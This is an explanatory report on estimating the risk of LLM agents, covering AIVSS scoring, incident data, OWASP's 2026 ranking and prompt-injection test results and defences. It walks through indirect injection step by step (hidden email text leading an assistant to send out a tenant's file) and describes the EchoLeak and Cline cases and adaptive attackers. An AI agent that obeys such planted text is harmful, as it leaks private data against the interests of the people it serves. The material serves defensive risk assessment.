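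To place such a rating on the five-step scale, the assessor also needs the number of attempts. If a company expects ten malicious emails a year and one in twenty succeeds, that makes 0.5 successful attacks a year, which is likelihood 3. The harder problem is finding a source for those two figures.

### AIVSS scores a flaw in an agent

Security teams already score software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public scale from 0 to 10. A CVSS score reflects how an attacker can reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, which privileges it requires and what damage it does to the affected system and connected systems. It doesn't estimate how often the flaw will be exploited each year or the financial loss that would result. OWASP has built the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) on top of CVSS. The current version, 0.8, dates from 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026,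 *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*).

The idea is that a flaw becomes more dangerous if it sits in an agent that can act on its own. The assessor gives each of ten features of the agent 0, 0.5 or 1:

- autonomy, or acting without human approval;
- the breadth and power of its tools;
- control through natural language;
- use of context from its surroundings;
- unpredictable variation in behaviour;
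- opacity, or how hard its decisions are to trace;
- memory that lasts between sessions;
- the ability to take on different identities;
- interaction with other agents;
- the ability to modify itself.

The sum of these ratings, from 0 to 10, goes into the first of two formulas, which calculates the extra risk from the agent (AARS, for Agentic AI Risk Score):

AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

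AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working demonstration, and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. OWASP uses 0.97 by default, arguing that a demonstration is almost as bad as an attack here because prompt injections are often plain text that anyone can copy. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent controls, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones that the organisation has tested under realistic conditions.

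For example, a flaw with a CVSS score of 6.0 is 4.0 below the maximum. If the agent has a factor sum of 7, its features add 4.0 × 0.7 × 0.97 = 2.716 to the score. Without mitigation, the AIVSS score is 8.716, which rounds to 8.7 and counts as High. Strong mitigation multiplies this by 0.67 and gives 5.8, which is Medium. This is below the original 6.0, even though OWASP describes the CVSS score as the baseline risk floor.

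AIVSS is most useful when a minor flaw is in a powerful agent. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant. The flaw has a CVSS score of only 2.1 but an AIVSS score of 7.1. OWASP advises restricting the agent, for instance by giving it fewer tools or a shorter memory, because repairing the flaw alone would hardly lower the score. The advice is sensible, but the formula exaggerates how much the agent adds to the risk. With a factor sum of 7 and the default multiplier, a harmless flaw with a CVSS score of zero would still score 6.8.

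The formula also compresses scores toward the top of the scale. For the same agent, flaws with CVSS scores of 3.0 and 9.0 score 7.8 and 9.7. OWASP's ten worked examples start with CVSS scores between 2.1 and 9.4, but without mitigation their final scores are all between 7.1 and 10.0. Seven are rated Critical and three High, so the ratings are little help to a team with limited time that has to decide where to start.

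OWASP warns that the scores are ordinal, so the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. Assessors should therefore never average scores across findings, and they should treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal because both are Critical. The warning also applies to the formula, because dividing the factor sum by ten averages ten ordinal ratings. This assumes that full autonomy adds exactly as much risk as full opacity.

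The need for a CVSS score is a bigger obstacle for a risk catalogue. CVSS describes a flaw that someone can exploit. A hallucinating model may be working as its developer built it, with no attacker whose privileges the assessor could rate. When an employee pastes a sick note into a private chatbot account, there may be no flaw in any software. An assessor could invent CVSS ratings for both cases, but the resulting score would mostly reflect the assessor's assumptions.

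CVSS is a loose fit even for genuine attacks on LLMs. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) cites a finding by Bahar and Wazan that the older CVSS 3.1 barely distinguishes between individual attacks on LLMs. Nagaraja and Bahsi therefore score whole attack paths, and they state their assumptions where no known software vulnerability matches a step. The finding may not fully apply to AIVSS, because AIVSS requires CVSS 4.0, which rates damage to connected systems separately.

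Another problem is that the lowest mitigation factor is 0.67, so even the best control can remove at most a third of the score. OWASP argues that nobody can fully predict how agents behave, so even tested controls leave some of the agent's added risk. It calls 0.67 a provisional value that the project's members agreed on, and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their controls work.

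The reason is convincing for a filter that tries to recognise malicious text, because an attacker may find wording that gets through. It is much weaker for the read-only database role, because the database rejects every change from that account, whatever input or hallucination led to the request, so the role blocks this path completely. The assessor could also record the restriction by lowering the tools rating from 1 to 0, but in the example above the score would only fall from 5.8 to 5.6. OWASP's reasoning concerns the risk that the agent adds, but the mitigation factor also multiplies the CVSS part.

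The same factor can be too generous, because it caps any flaw with strong mitigation at 6.7 (10 × 0.67), which is Medium, even if a failure of the control would be catastrophic. Nagaraja and Bahsi's CVSS-based method avoids this flat discount by changing only the CVSS ratings that a control affects and then recalculating the path. If a control cuts off one path completely, the assessor can simply close that line in the register, note which control closed it, and reopen it if anyone restores the agent's write access.

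## What evidence can a likelihood estimate rest on?

A yearly likelihood combines how often a situation arises with how often the event then follows, and these two figures usually need different evidence. An organisation's mail logs may show how many suspicious emails reach its AI assistant, but the organisation has to test the assistant to find out how many would fool it. Public incident records may not be a reliable source for the combined figure, because they can differ sharply from expert opinion, as they do on prompt injection in OWASP's latest ranking.

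### Splitting the estimate

Suppose a housing association has an AI assistant that reads tenants' emails and can look up their files. Its risk register lists the event "hidden text in an email makes the assistant send a tenant's file to an outsider". If 12 such emails arrive in a year and one in 20 succeeds, the association should expect 12 × 0.05 = 0.6 events a year.

The same split works without an attacker. If the assistant answers 20,000 questions a year and 1% of the answers contain a false statement about rent or repairs, it gives 200 false answers a year. If staff catch 95% of them, somebody may act on the remaining 10. The association can get the 20,000 from its logs, but it has to check a sample of answers to estimate the 1%.

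| Evidence | How often the situation arises | How often it then succeeds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own logs | Direct counts of emails, queries and uploads | Only the successes that somebody noticed | Short history |
| Laboratory tests | Nothing | Share of attempts that work against one setup | Real attackers may behave differently |
| Incident records | Proof that an event happens, and how | Little, because failed attempts rarely appear | No count of the organisations at risk |
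| Surveys | How common a practice or incident is among respondents | Little | Depends on who answers |
| Expert judgement | An estimate where data are missing | The same | Experts can share a blind spot |

The association's own logs are the most trustworthy evidence for frequent events, but a few years without an event are only weak evidence that it is rare. If an event happens independently at an average rate of three a year, about 5% of years will pass without one (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). One clean year therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above three a year. In general, the upper limit is three divided by the number of clean years. To justify the lowest rank on the five-step scale, less than once in 20 years, from its own records alone, the association would need 60 clean years. The same rule applies to tests, so after 300 attempts without a success, the upper limit on the success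 rate is 1%.

### OWASP's ranking of August 2026

OWASP (2026) published the new edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* on 3 August 2026. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For this one, the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI, and built classifiers to sort them into categories. Co-chair Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that 6,639 of the records had enough detail for the classifiers to sort. The other 1,075 (14%) were not used in the ranking.

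The practitioners' vote counts for three quarters of the result and the incidents for one quarter. The project leaders chose these weights so that one noisy year of data could not overturn the judgement of hundreds of practitioners.

| 2026 | Entry | 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input that changes the model's behaviour against the developer's intention |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Confidential data reaching an unauthorised channel |
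| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Too many functions, permissions or too much autonomy |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Compromised models, data, adapters or platforms |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Tampering with data or with the tuning of a model |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Uncontrolled use that blocks the service or runs up costs |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | False output that looks credible enough to act on |
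| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Leaks of instructions and other text that users should not see |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the similarity search behind retrieval stores |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Unchecked model output passed to other software |

Four of the five catalogue entries have a close counterpart in this list. Shadow AI has none, presumably because the list covers applications that an organisation builds or runs itself.

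According to Respan, a company that sells testing for AI agents, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency ranked similarly in the vote and the incident record. The two rankings differ most on misinformation, which came near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* attributes this to security staff thinking first of risks that involve an attacker. That is plausible, and commercial interests may also contribute. Wilson works for the security company Exabeam, and OWASP announced four new industry sponsors together with the list. Mend.io also concludes that the most expensive failures have no attacker, but this doesn't follow from a count of incidents, which doesn't measure their cost.

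Prompt injection, by contrast, came first in the vote but would miss the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. A weighted average of ranks would not have kept it in first place. Ranked first in the vote and eleventh at best on incidents, it would score at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, which is worse than an entry that came second or third in both. OWASP therefore probably combined scores rather than ranks, so that a big lead in the vote could make up for a low incident count.

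An assessor cannot convert a place on this list into a yearly frequency, because OWASP's count does not include how many organisations were exposed to each threat. Suppose a database holds 400 incidents of one kind, from a million exposed organisations, and 100 of another, from 10,000. The second kind has a quarter of the incidents but is 25 times as frequent per exposed organisation. An assessor can still use the list to check for forgotten threats, and the high incident count for misinformation is a good reason to include hallucination.

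### Why are there so few recorded prompt injections?

OWASP argues that the count of publicly recorded prompt injection exploits understates the risk because of a "defense effect". Security teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

Effective defences may partly explain the low counts, but the people who offer this explanation also describe the defences as weak. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, protection has to come mainly from limits on what a model can do once an attack succeeds, and the databases should contain plenty of incidents from organisations without such limits. Teams have also defended confidential data for decades, yet disclosure ranks high in the incident record. The explanation is also hard to refute, because Invicti's *OWASP LLM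 Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, takes low counts as a sign that the defences are working, but a high count would also have justified first place.

Alternatively, real attacks may be rare. Criminals may earn enough from ordinary fraudulent emails, which deceive people and require no knowledge of the victim's software.

Attacks may also succeed without anyone recording them. A hijacked assistant uses its own valid access, so its log may show only a normal file lookup and a normal email. A company that does notice the attack has little reason to disclose it publicly. Vulnerability databases mainly catalogue flaws in products that many customers use, so they would rarely include a badly configured assistant at one housing association.

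The incidents may also be in the corpus under another category. Prompt injection is a technique, while most other entries on the list describe a weakness or a result. If hidden text makes an agent leak a file, a classifier could reasonably label the case as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure or excessive agency. If the report describes only the leak, even a careful human reader could not tell that an injection caused it.

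Better data could separate these explanations. Researchers could set up decoy assistants with fake records, some defended and some not, and count the attacks on them. Auditors could confidentially search the logs of a random sample of organisations, including those that have never reported anything.

| Explanation | Decoy assistants | Confidential audit |
|---|---|---|
| Defences work | Many attacks, which succeed mainly on undefended decoys | Many blocked attempts; successes mainly where defences are weak |
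| Attacks are rare | Few attacks | Few attempts anywhere |
| Attacks go unrecorded | Many attacks, with successes on defended decoys too | Many successes that no public database contains |

To test for misfiling, someone would have to reread a sample of OWASP's records and label the technique and the result separately.

Two incident lists can help estimate how many cases both missed. Suppose one list has 40 successful injections, another has 30, and 6 cases appear on both. The second list includes 6 of the first list's 40, or 15%. If it includes the same share of all cases, there were about 30 / 0.15 = 200, although the two lists together contain only 64. The method assumes that the lists are independent. If one list includes cases copied from the other, the overlap is larger and the estimate is too low.

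Until such data exist, neither the low count nor first place in the vote is a good basis for estimating the likelihood of prompt injection. The housing association will learn more from its own mail logs and a test of its assistant.

### Biases in databases, surveys and tests

An incident gets into a database only if somebody notices it, sees AI as the cause and reports it. This favours public, strange or embarrassing cases over quiet ones. MIT publishes charts of the reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harm linked to AI, and warns that reporting is voluntary, that the quality of reports varies and that some sampling bias is inevitable. An LLM assigns the categories, so its errors carry over into the charts. According to MIT, only 2% of the reported incidents happened before deployment. That figure probably reflects how rarely outsiders learn what goes wrong inside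 a laboratory more than it reflects how safe development is.

Many collections also combine real harm with demonstrations. A demonstration proves that an attack is possible, so it informs the success half of the estimate, but it contributes nothing to the frequency half. The *Agent Incident Registry*, run by the vendor Enkrypt AI, keeps the two apart and argues, a little too strongly, that counts mean nothing once a list mixes them. The public dataset *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* contains 7,725 "real-world and research incidents", from prompt injection to deepfakes. It marks each as curated, reviewed or automatic, so a user can leave out entries that no person has checked. A company that wants to know how often attackers hijack assistants like its own would also have to remove unrelated entries, such as the deepfakes.

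The records may improve because the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours since 11 September 2026, as Constantin explains in *The hardest AI security problems ...* (2026). The duty covers products but not how a customer deploys an agent, so the manufacturer has no vulnerability to report if the housing association gives a sound product too much access.

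Surveys can reach organisations that never report an incident, but the result depends heavily on who replies. Suppose a vendor writes to 1,000 companies, 100 answer, and 30 of those had an AI incident in the past year. The headline figure will be 30%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 3%, if none of the other 900 companies had an incident, to 93%, if all of them did. A vendor that sells protection also benefits from a broad definition of "incident", and its mailing list may consist of people already looking for protection. The assessor should look for the number of people invited, the exact question and the definition before using any percentage.

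An advantage of tests is that the tester knows how many attempts failed. But the result applies only to the model, tools and attacks tested. Respan, which sells such tests, cautions that a good result means only that the tester did not confirm any severe problem within the chosen scope and budget. If a benchmark's attacks are public, developers can adapt their models to them, and the measured success rate will then be too low for new attacks. A test that uses only attacks that worked before may overstate how often the average criminal would succeed.

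The estimate also depends on whether the success rate is per attempt or per attacker, since the two can differ by a factor of more than ten in the same test. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 33% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.98²⁰).

### Old figures lose their value quickly

A base rate is the frequency of an event in comparable past cases. Ten-year-old figures on office fires are still useful because office buildings have hardly changed, but AI systems change so quickly that past cases soon stop being comparable. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that when OWASP compiled its first list, most LLM applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools. By 2026, agents with lasting memory and access to files had become the norm, so an incident rate from the earlier period comes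 from a different kind of system.

Changes to an AI system can raise or lower its risk. A new model may resist attacks that worked on the old one, and a new tool may turn a harmless error into an expensive one. More years of data would normally narrow a likelihood estimate, but data from before such changes may also make it wrong.

The categories also change between editions. Respan points out that the meaning of the label LLM06 changed from excessive agency in 2025 to unbounded consumption in 2026. Prompt injection now explicitly includes instructions hidden in images and sound. Anyone comparing counts from two editions first has to check that they cover the same thing.

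### Recording what the estimate is worth

The ranges that NIST suggests are more useful if the register also records how confident the assessor is in each one, where it came from and when it expires. The housing association's entry might look like this:

- Malicious emails that reach the assistant: 2 to 40 a year, 90% confidence, from three months of mail logs.
- Share that succeeds: 1% to 20%, 90% confidence, from a small test of its own assistant.
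- Loss per event: €5,000 to €100,000, 90% confidence, from the legal department's estimate.
- Next review: in six months, or at once if the supplier changes the model or the assistant gets a new tool.

A confidence of 90% means that, over many estimates, about nine in ten ranges should contain the true value. The association can check this later. If only half of its past ranges contained the true value, its future ranges need to be wider.

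Multiplying the two low ends and the two high ends gives 0.02 to 8 events a year. That range is too wide for 90% confidence, because both values are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction. If the values are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range is about 0.05 to 3.3 events a year, with a middle value of 0.4. This is likelihood 3 on the five-step scale, but it could easily be 2 or 4.

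Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a widely used method for carrying such ranges through to money. It works with the same three quantities as the association's entry: attempts, the share that succeeds and the loss per event. (FAIR calls the share "vulnerability", so the word means a probability there and not a weakness.) A computer then simulates many possible years to produce the kind of loss exceedance curve that Krisper recommends:

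1. It draws a number of malicious emails per year and a success share from their ranges, and multiplies them to get an event rate.
2. It draws the number of events in that year at random from the rate, which will often be zero.
3. It draws a loss for each event and adds up the losses.
4. It repeats this thousands of times and sorts the yearly totals.

With the association's figures and the same bell curves, about 60% of simulated years have no loss. The average loss is around €31,000 a year, and losses exceed €100,000 in about 9% of years. The association can then repeat the calculation with a control in place. If the control cuts the success share to a tenth of its previous value, the expected loss falls by about €28,000 a year, which the association can compare with the control's price.

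The curve adds no evidence to the ranges it is calculated from, however precise it looks. If the mail logs missed most of the malicious emails and 400 a year reach the assistant, the average loss is more than €900,000 instead of €31,000.

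## How does prompt injection work, how likely is it to succeed, and what limits it?

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the text it processes as one sequence of tokens. In tests from 2026, about 0.1% to more than 90% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model, the task and above all the attacker. No training method or filter has yet blocked every attack, so an organisation that connects a model to private data and email also has to limit what a successful attack can do.

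### From a hidden instruction to an action

Suppose the housing association's assistant can read tenants' emails, look up their files and send email. An indirect attack could go like this:

1. An outsider writes an ordinary repair request and adds a passage in white type, which tells the assistant to send a certain tenant's file to an outside address.
2. A clerk asks the assistant to summarise the morning's emails.
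3. The software copies the emails, including the white text, into the prompt after the developer's instructions and the clerk's request.
4. The model continues the text. If the hidden passage has enough influence on the next tokens, the model writes a request to look up the file and email it.
5. Ordinary software receives a correctly formatted request from an account that may do both things, so it carries the request out.
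6. The clerk gets a normal summary.

The attacker needs no password or malicious software and doesn't have to choose a victim. Anthropic's *System Card* for its model Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that follows the instructions in it.

EchoLeak was a weakness of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents to answer employees' questions. Researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider's email could enter Copilot's prompt when an employee later asked about a related subject. Copilot could then put internal data in a web address within its answer, and the employee's software would contact that address automatically when it displayed the answer. Data could therefore get out without the employee clicking on anything or Copilot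 having permission to send email. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and disclosed it in June 2025, saying that it had affected no customers.

### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Among classical threats, SQL injection looks most similar to prompt injection. A vulnerable program builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types as a surname, so a visitor who types part of a command can get the database to run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a gap for the surname and sends the surname separately. What the command does is already fixed, so the database can only compare the visitor's text with stored surnames. This works for every possible input, including new attacks.

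In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. A database treats commands and data differently, while an LLM only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can label untrusted text or train the model to give it less weight, but they are adding a distinction that the underlying technology does not have.

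David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the "confused deputy", a program with wide permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into using them. In the textbook case, a shared program has permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission names the file as the place to save some output, and the program overwrites the bills. A programmer can fix this by making the program check the user's permissions before each write. The housing association's assistant has the clerk's access and receives a stranger's request, but checking the clerk's permissions does not help, because the clerk did start the task. The software also cannot reliably determine from the model's output whose words led to the tool request. David C therefore calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and suggests not using one where the system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

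This is a convincing argument that nobody can guarantee a model's resistance. But people have no built-in boundary between data and instructions either, and associations employ clerks even though a persuasive caller can talk one into revealing a tenant's address. An assessor also needs to know how often attacks succeed, which the argument doesn't establish.

### What the competition and the developers' tests found

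*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and government institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of them (3%) succeeded. In most scenarios, the attack had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. In one, the attack had to make an agent sorting emails mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

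Some attacks succeeded against all 13 models, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Claude Opus 4.5, participants found at least one working attack in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%).

Participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which a real attacker would usually have to find out or guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for attacks that must work in a single turn. But the bound is not strict, because the competition did not cover attackers who adapt over several exchanges, and an attempt counted as a failure if the participant never submitted it for judging.

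Gray Swan has since turned successful attacks from its competitions into a benchmark. The table combines results from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 and the September card for Fable 5.1.

| Model | Attack set | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July: 28 scenarios, 1,130 attacks | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | 20.0% |
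| Claude Opus 5 | September: 37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | September | Not stated | 9.2% |

The rate for Opus 5 more than doubled in two months. The September set contained new attacks, and Anthropic had also changed the test so that safety filters could redirect some requests to an older model. An assessor who entered the 2.0% in a risk register in July would have had an outdated figure by autumn.

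Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 performs similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but warns that it is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開* (三村, 2026), a Japanese comparison of the models, places Opus 5.5 level with Fable 5.1 in the group with the lowest rates on Gray Swan's test.

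A developer's headline figure may also cover a different type of attack from the one an organisation faces. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how the company trained GPT-5.6 Sol against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that improves by practising on defending models. According to The Hacker News (2026), the new model failed six times less often than GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct injections. It hardly improved on Gray Swan's indirect attacks, however, which succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5.5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same contrast in OpenAI's own results, where attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. The indirect figure is the relevant one for an assistant that reads strangers' emails.

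### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 39%. Real test results depart from this calculation as the number of attempts grows. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from a test in which the model operated a computer through its screen. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives similar figures for an older model against very strong attacks.

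| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Success if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, September benchmark | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 6% |
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, computer screen | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |

If attempts were independent, the attacker of Opus 4.6 would have reached a 78.6% success rate after eight tries instead of 200. The attacker probably needed more because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. Anthropic's later system cards use 14 scenarios for this kind of test, and 11 of 14 is 78.6%. If the February test also had 14, all 200 attempts failed in three scenarios, while attacks succeeded quickly in others. With safeguards, the success rate was 57.1%, or 8 of 14.

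The same thing can happen across organisations. Suppose that 5% of attempts work against one company's assistant and none work against those of nine others. The average success rate is 0.5%, but a company cannot tell from that average whether its own assistant is the weak one. After 100 attempts on each assistant, the weak one has almost certainly failed and the others have not, so about 10% of the companies have had a breach, rather than the 39% expected if every assistant had the average rate.

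Attackers who learn from their failures can raise the success rate. In the competition, successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants had not run out of working attacks by the end.

### Zero successes and the adaptive attacker

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a test in which no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic had switched on its strongest safeguards, called auto mode, which combine a filter on incoming content with another that blocks dangerous tool calls. Without these safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios when the model used extended reasoning.

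Zero failures in 129 scenarios is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 2.3% (3 / 129), with 95% confidence. The ten attempts in each scenario were not independent, so we cannot divide this limit by ten. The limit applies only to scenarios and attackers like those in the test.

The usual objection to such results is that a real attacker can study the defence first. Nasr and colleagues tested this in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) by developing new attacks against each of 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

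Later results support the objection, at least for coding. Gray Swan's Shade is an automated attacker that refines its attacks through practice. In July, 0.56% of its attempts against Opus 5 in coding tasks succeeded. In September, Gray Swan used a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. It succeeded in 90.93% of its attempts against Opus 5 and at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. Filters on incoming content reduced the rate to 18.21%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in every scenario within its 200 tries.

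Anthropic replies that this is a stress test, not a forecast, because Shade had trained on the same 40 scenarios. Real attackers do not know their target so well, and repeated attempts may give them away. This is a good argument when an attacker sends one email to thousands of unknown companies, but a weaker one for a standard product, because the attacker can rent a copy and practise on it in private before emailing the victim.

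In the September browser tests, again no attacks succeeded, this time across 110 scenarios, for both Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 with auto mode. But the attacks came from tests against the older Opus 4.7, so the results are weak evidence about an attacker who trains against the newest model together with its safeguards.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The near-zero results don't contradict this, because a low success rate for known attacks does not guarantee a low rate for new ones. A low rate may be enough for an assistant that could at worst misfile a repair request, but if a single successful attack could disclose every tenant's file, the association should not rely on the model's resistance alone.

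### Attacks outside the laboratory

Attackers and advertisers are already using prompt injection, but the known cases aren't enough to calculate a yearly rate. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that 31 companies had put hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking the button also sent the visitor's AI assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. This is closer to aggressive marketing than to theft, but ordinary businesses now have a motive to use injection.

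In a more serious case the same month, somebody published an unauthorised release of the coding assistant Cline that installed the agent OpenClaw on developers' computers. Shortly before, the researcher Adnan Khan had shown that text in a public bug report could hijack the AI that sorted Cline's bug reports, and that this could give an attacker a way to reach the credentials for publishing releases. The attacker apparently used this method.

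OWASP's incident records contain few such attacks, so the number of attempts remains the weakest part of the estimate. The assumption about the attacker matters just as much. If 12 malicious emails a year reach the housing association's assistant, the register could show any of these:

| Success rate taken from | Rate per attempt | Events a year | Likelihood rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, September benchmark | 0.4% | 0.05 | 1 |
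| GPT-5.6 Sol, July benchmark | 3.1% | 0.4 | 3 |
| Opus 5 with filters, strongest Shade attacker | 18% | 2.2 | 4 |

The first and third rows concern the same model. The first is the better guide for mass mailings, but a determined attacker who has practised on the product will probably get results closer to the third. An association with nothing unusual to steal will mostly face mass mailings. A law firm or a defence supplier should give the determined attacker a separate line in its risk catalogue.

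### What raises likelihood and impact

Likelihood depends mainly on who can put text in front of the model and how often they can try:

- Anyone in the world can write to a public mailbox, whereas only employees can edit an internal handbook.
- An attacker who can see the assistant's replies learns from each failure.
- If nobody looks at failed tool requests, the attacker can keep trying.

Impact depends on what the model can reach and where it can send it:

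- Private data in the same prompt or within reach of a tool can leak.
- Email, web requests, shared documents and automatically loaded images can all carry data out.
- Payments, deletions and published software are hard to take back.

The programmer Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022, calls the combination of untrusted text, private data and an outbound channel the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents data theft, but an agent without an outbound channel can still do other harm, such as deleting a file.

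### Controls inside the model and around it

Marking is the easiest control to implement. The developer encloses outside text in labels or alters it in a recognisable way, and instructs the model to treat it only as data. David C cites Microsoft research in which marking made injection harder. But attackers can imitate the labels, and fake syntax and separators were among the techniques that worked best against both Claude and GPT models in the competition.

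Filters check incoming text for anything that looks like an instruction. A list of forbidden phrases helps little because, as David C points out, an attacker can keep rephrasing the same instruction. Trained classifiers do better. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its improved safeguards cut the success rate of an adaptive attacker against Opus 4.5 in the Chrome browser from 8.0% to 1.4%, and added that even 1% is a meaningful risk. But the benefit varies by task. On the computer-screen test in September, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.07% of the time both with and without filters.

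Filters can also have side effects. Anthropic uses another set of classifiers to stop people from misusing Fable 5.1 for hacking, and these pass suspicious requests to the older Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the stronger Shade attacker, 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was against it. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. A buyer should therefore ask for test results from the whole product, including any fallback model.

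Developers can train a model to resist injection. During training, Anthropic shows the model web content with injected instructions and rewards it for refusing to follow them. The low attack success rates of recent models suggest that this works well against familiar attacks. General ability does not replace this training, since Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between a model's score on a science test and its resistance. Training does not guarantee resistance either. Meta built its model SecAlign-70B to resist injection, but it was among the open-weight models that generally did worse than Claude and GPT.

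These three controls lower the chance that the model follows a hidden instruction. Other controls are designed on the assumption that it will eventually follow one, and use ordinary software to restrict what happens next.

The best-known example is CaMeL, from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich. Suppose a clerk asks the assistant to email the repair date in the plumber's message to the tenant of flat 12. CaMeL works in four steps:

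1. A planning model sees only the clerk's request. It writes a short program: find the plumber's message, extract the date, look up the tenant's address, send the date there.
2. A second model without any tools reads the plumber's message and returns a date.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from.
4. Before sending, the software checks a rule, such as that the recipient's address must come from the tenant file and never from an email.

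A hidden instruction in the plumber's message cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the message. It can still make the second model return the wrong date, so CaMeL protects the choice of actions but doesn't ensure that the content is accurate. Someone also has to write CaMeL's rules, and the system struggles when the next step depends on what a message says. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. That drop is acceptable for an agent with access to confidential files, but perhaps too large for one that only sorts newsletters.

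*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Some are much simpler than CaMeL. In one, the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. In another, a separate model call handles each email and returns only values from a fixed set, such as "repair" and "urgent". An instruction hidden in one email can then falsify that email's entry but cannot affect the others.

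The simplest rule is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. David C takes this rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger who writes to the housing association may report a broken boiler but may not open tenants' files, so while the stranger's email is in the assistant's prompt, the assistant should only be able to create a repair ticket. The software doesn't need to recognise an attack to apply this rule, but it must know who wrote the text. It may grant too many privileges if a tenant forwards someone else's message or a criminal has taken over a colleague's mailbox.

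### A summariser and an email agent

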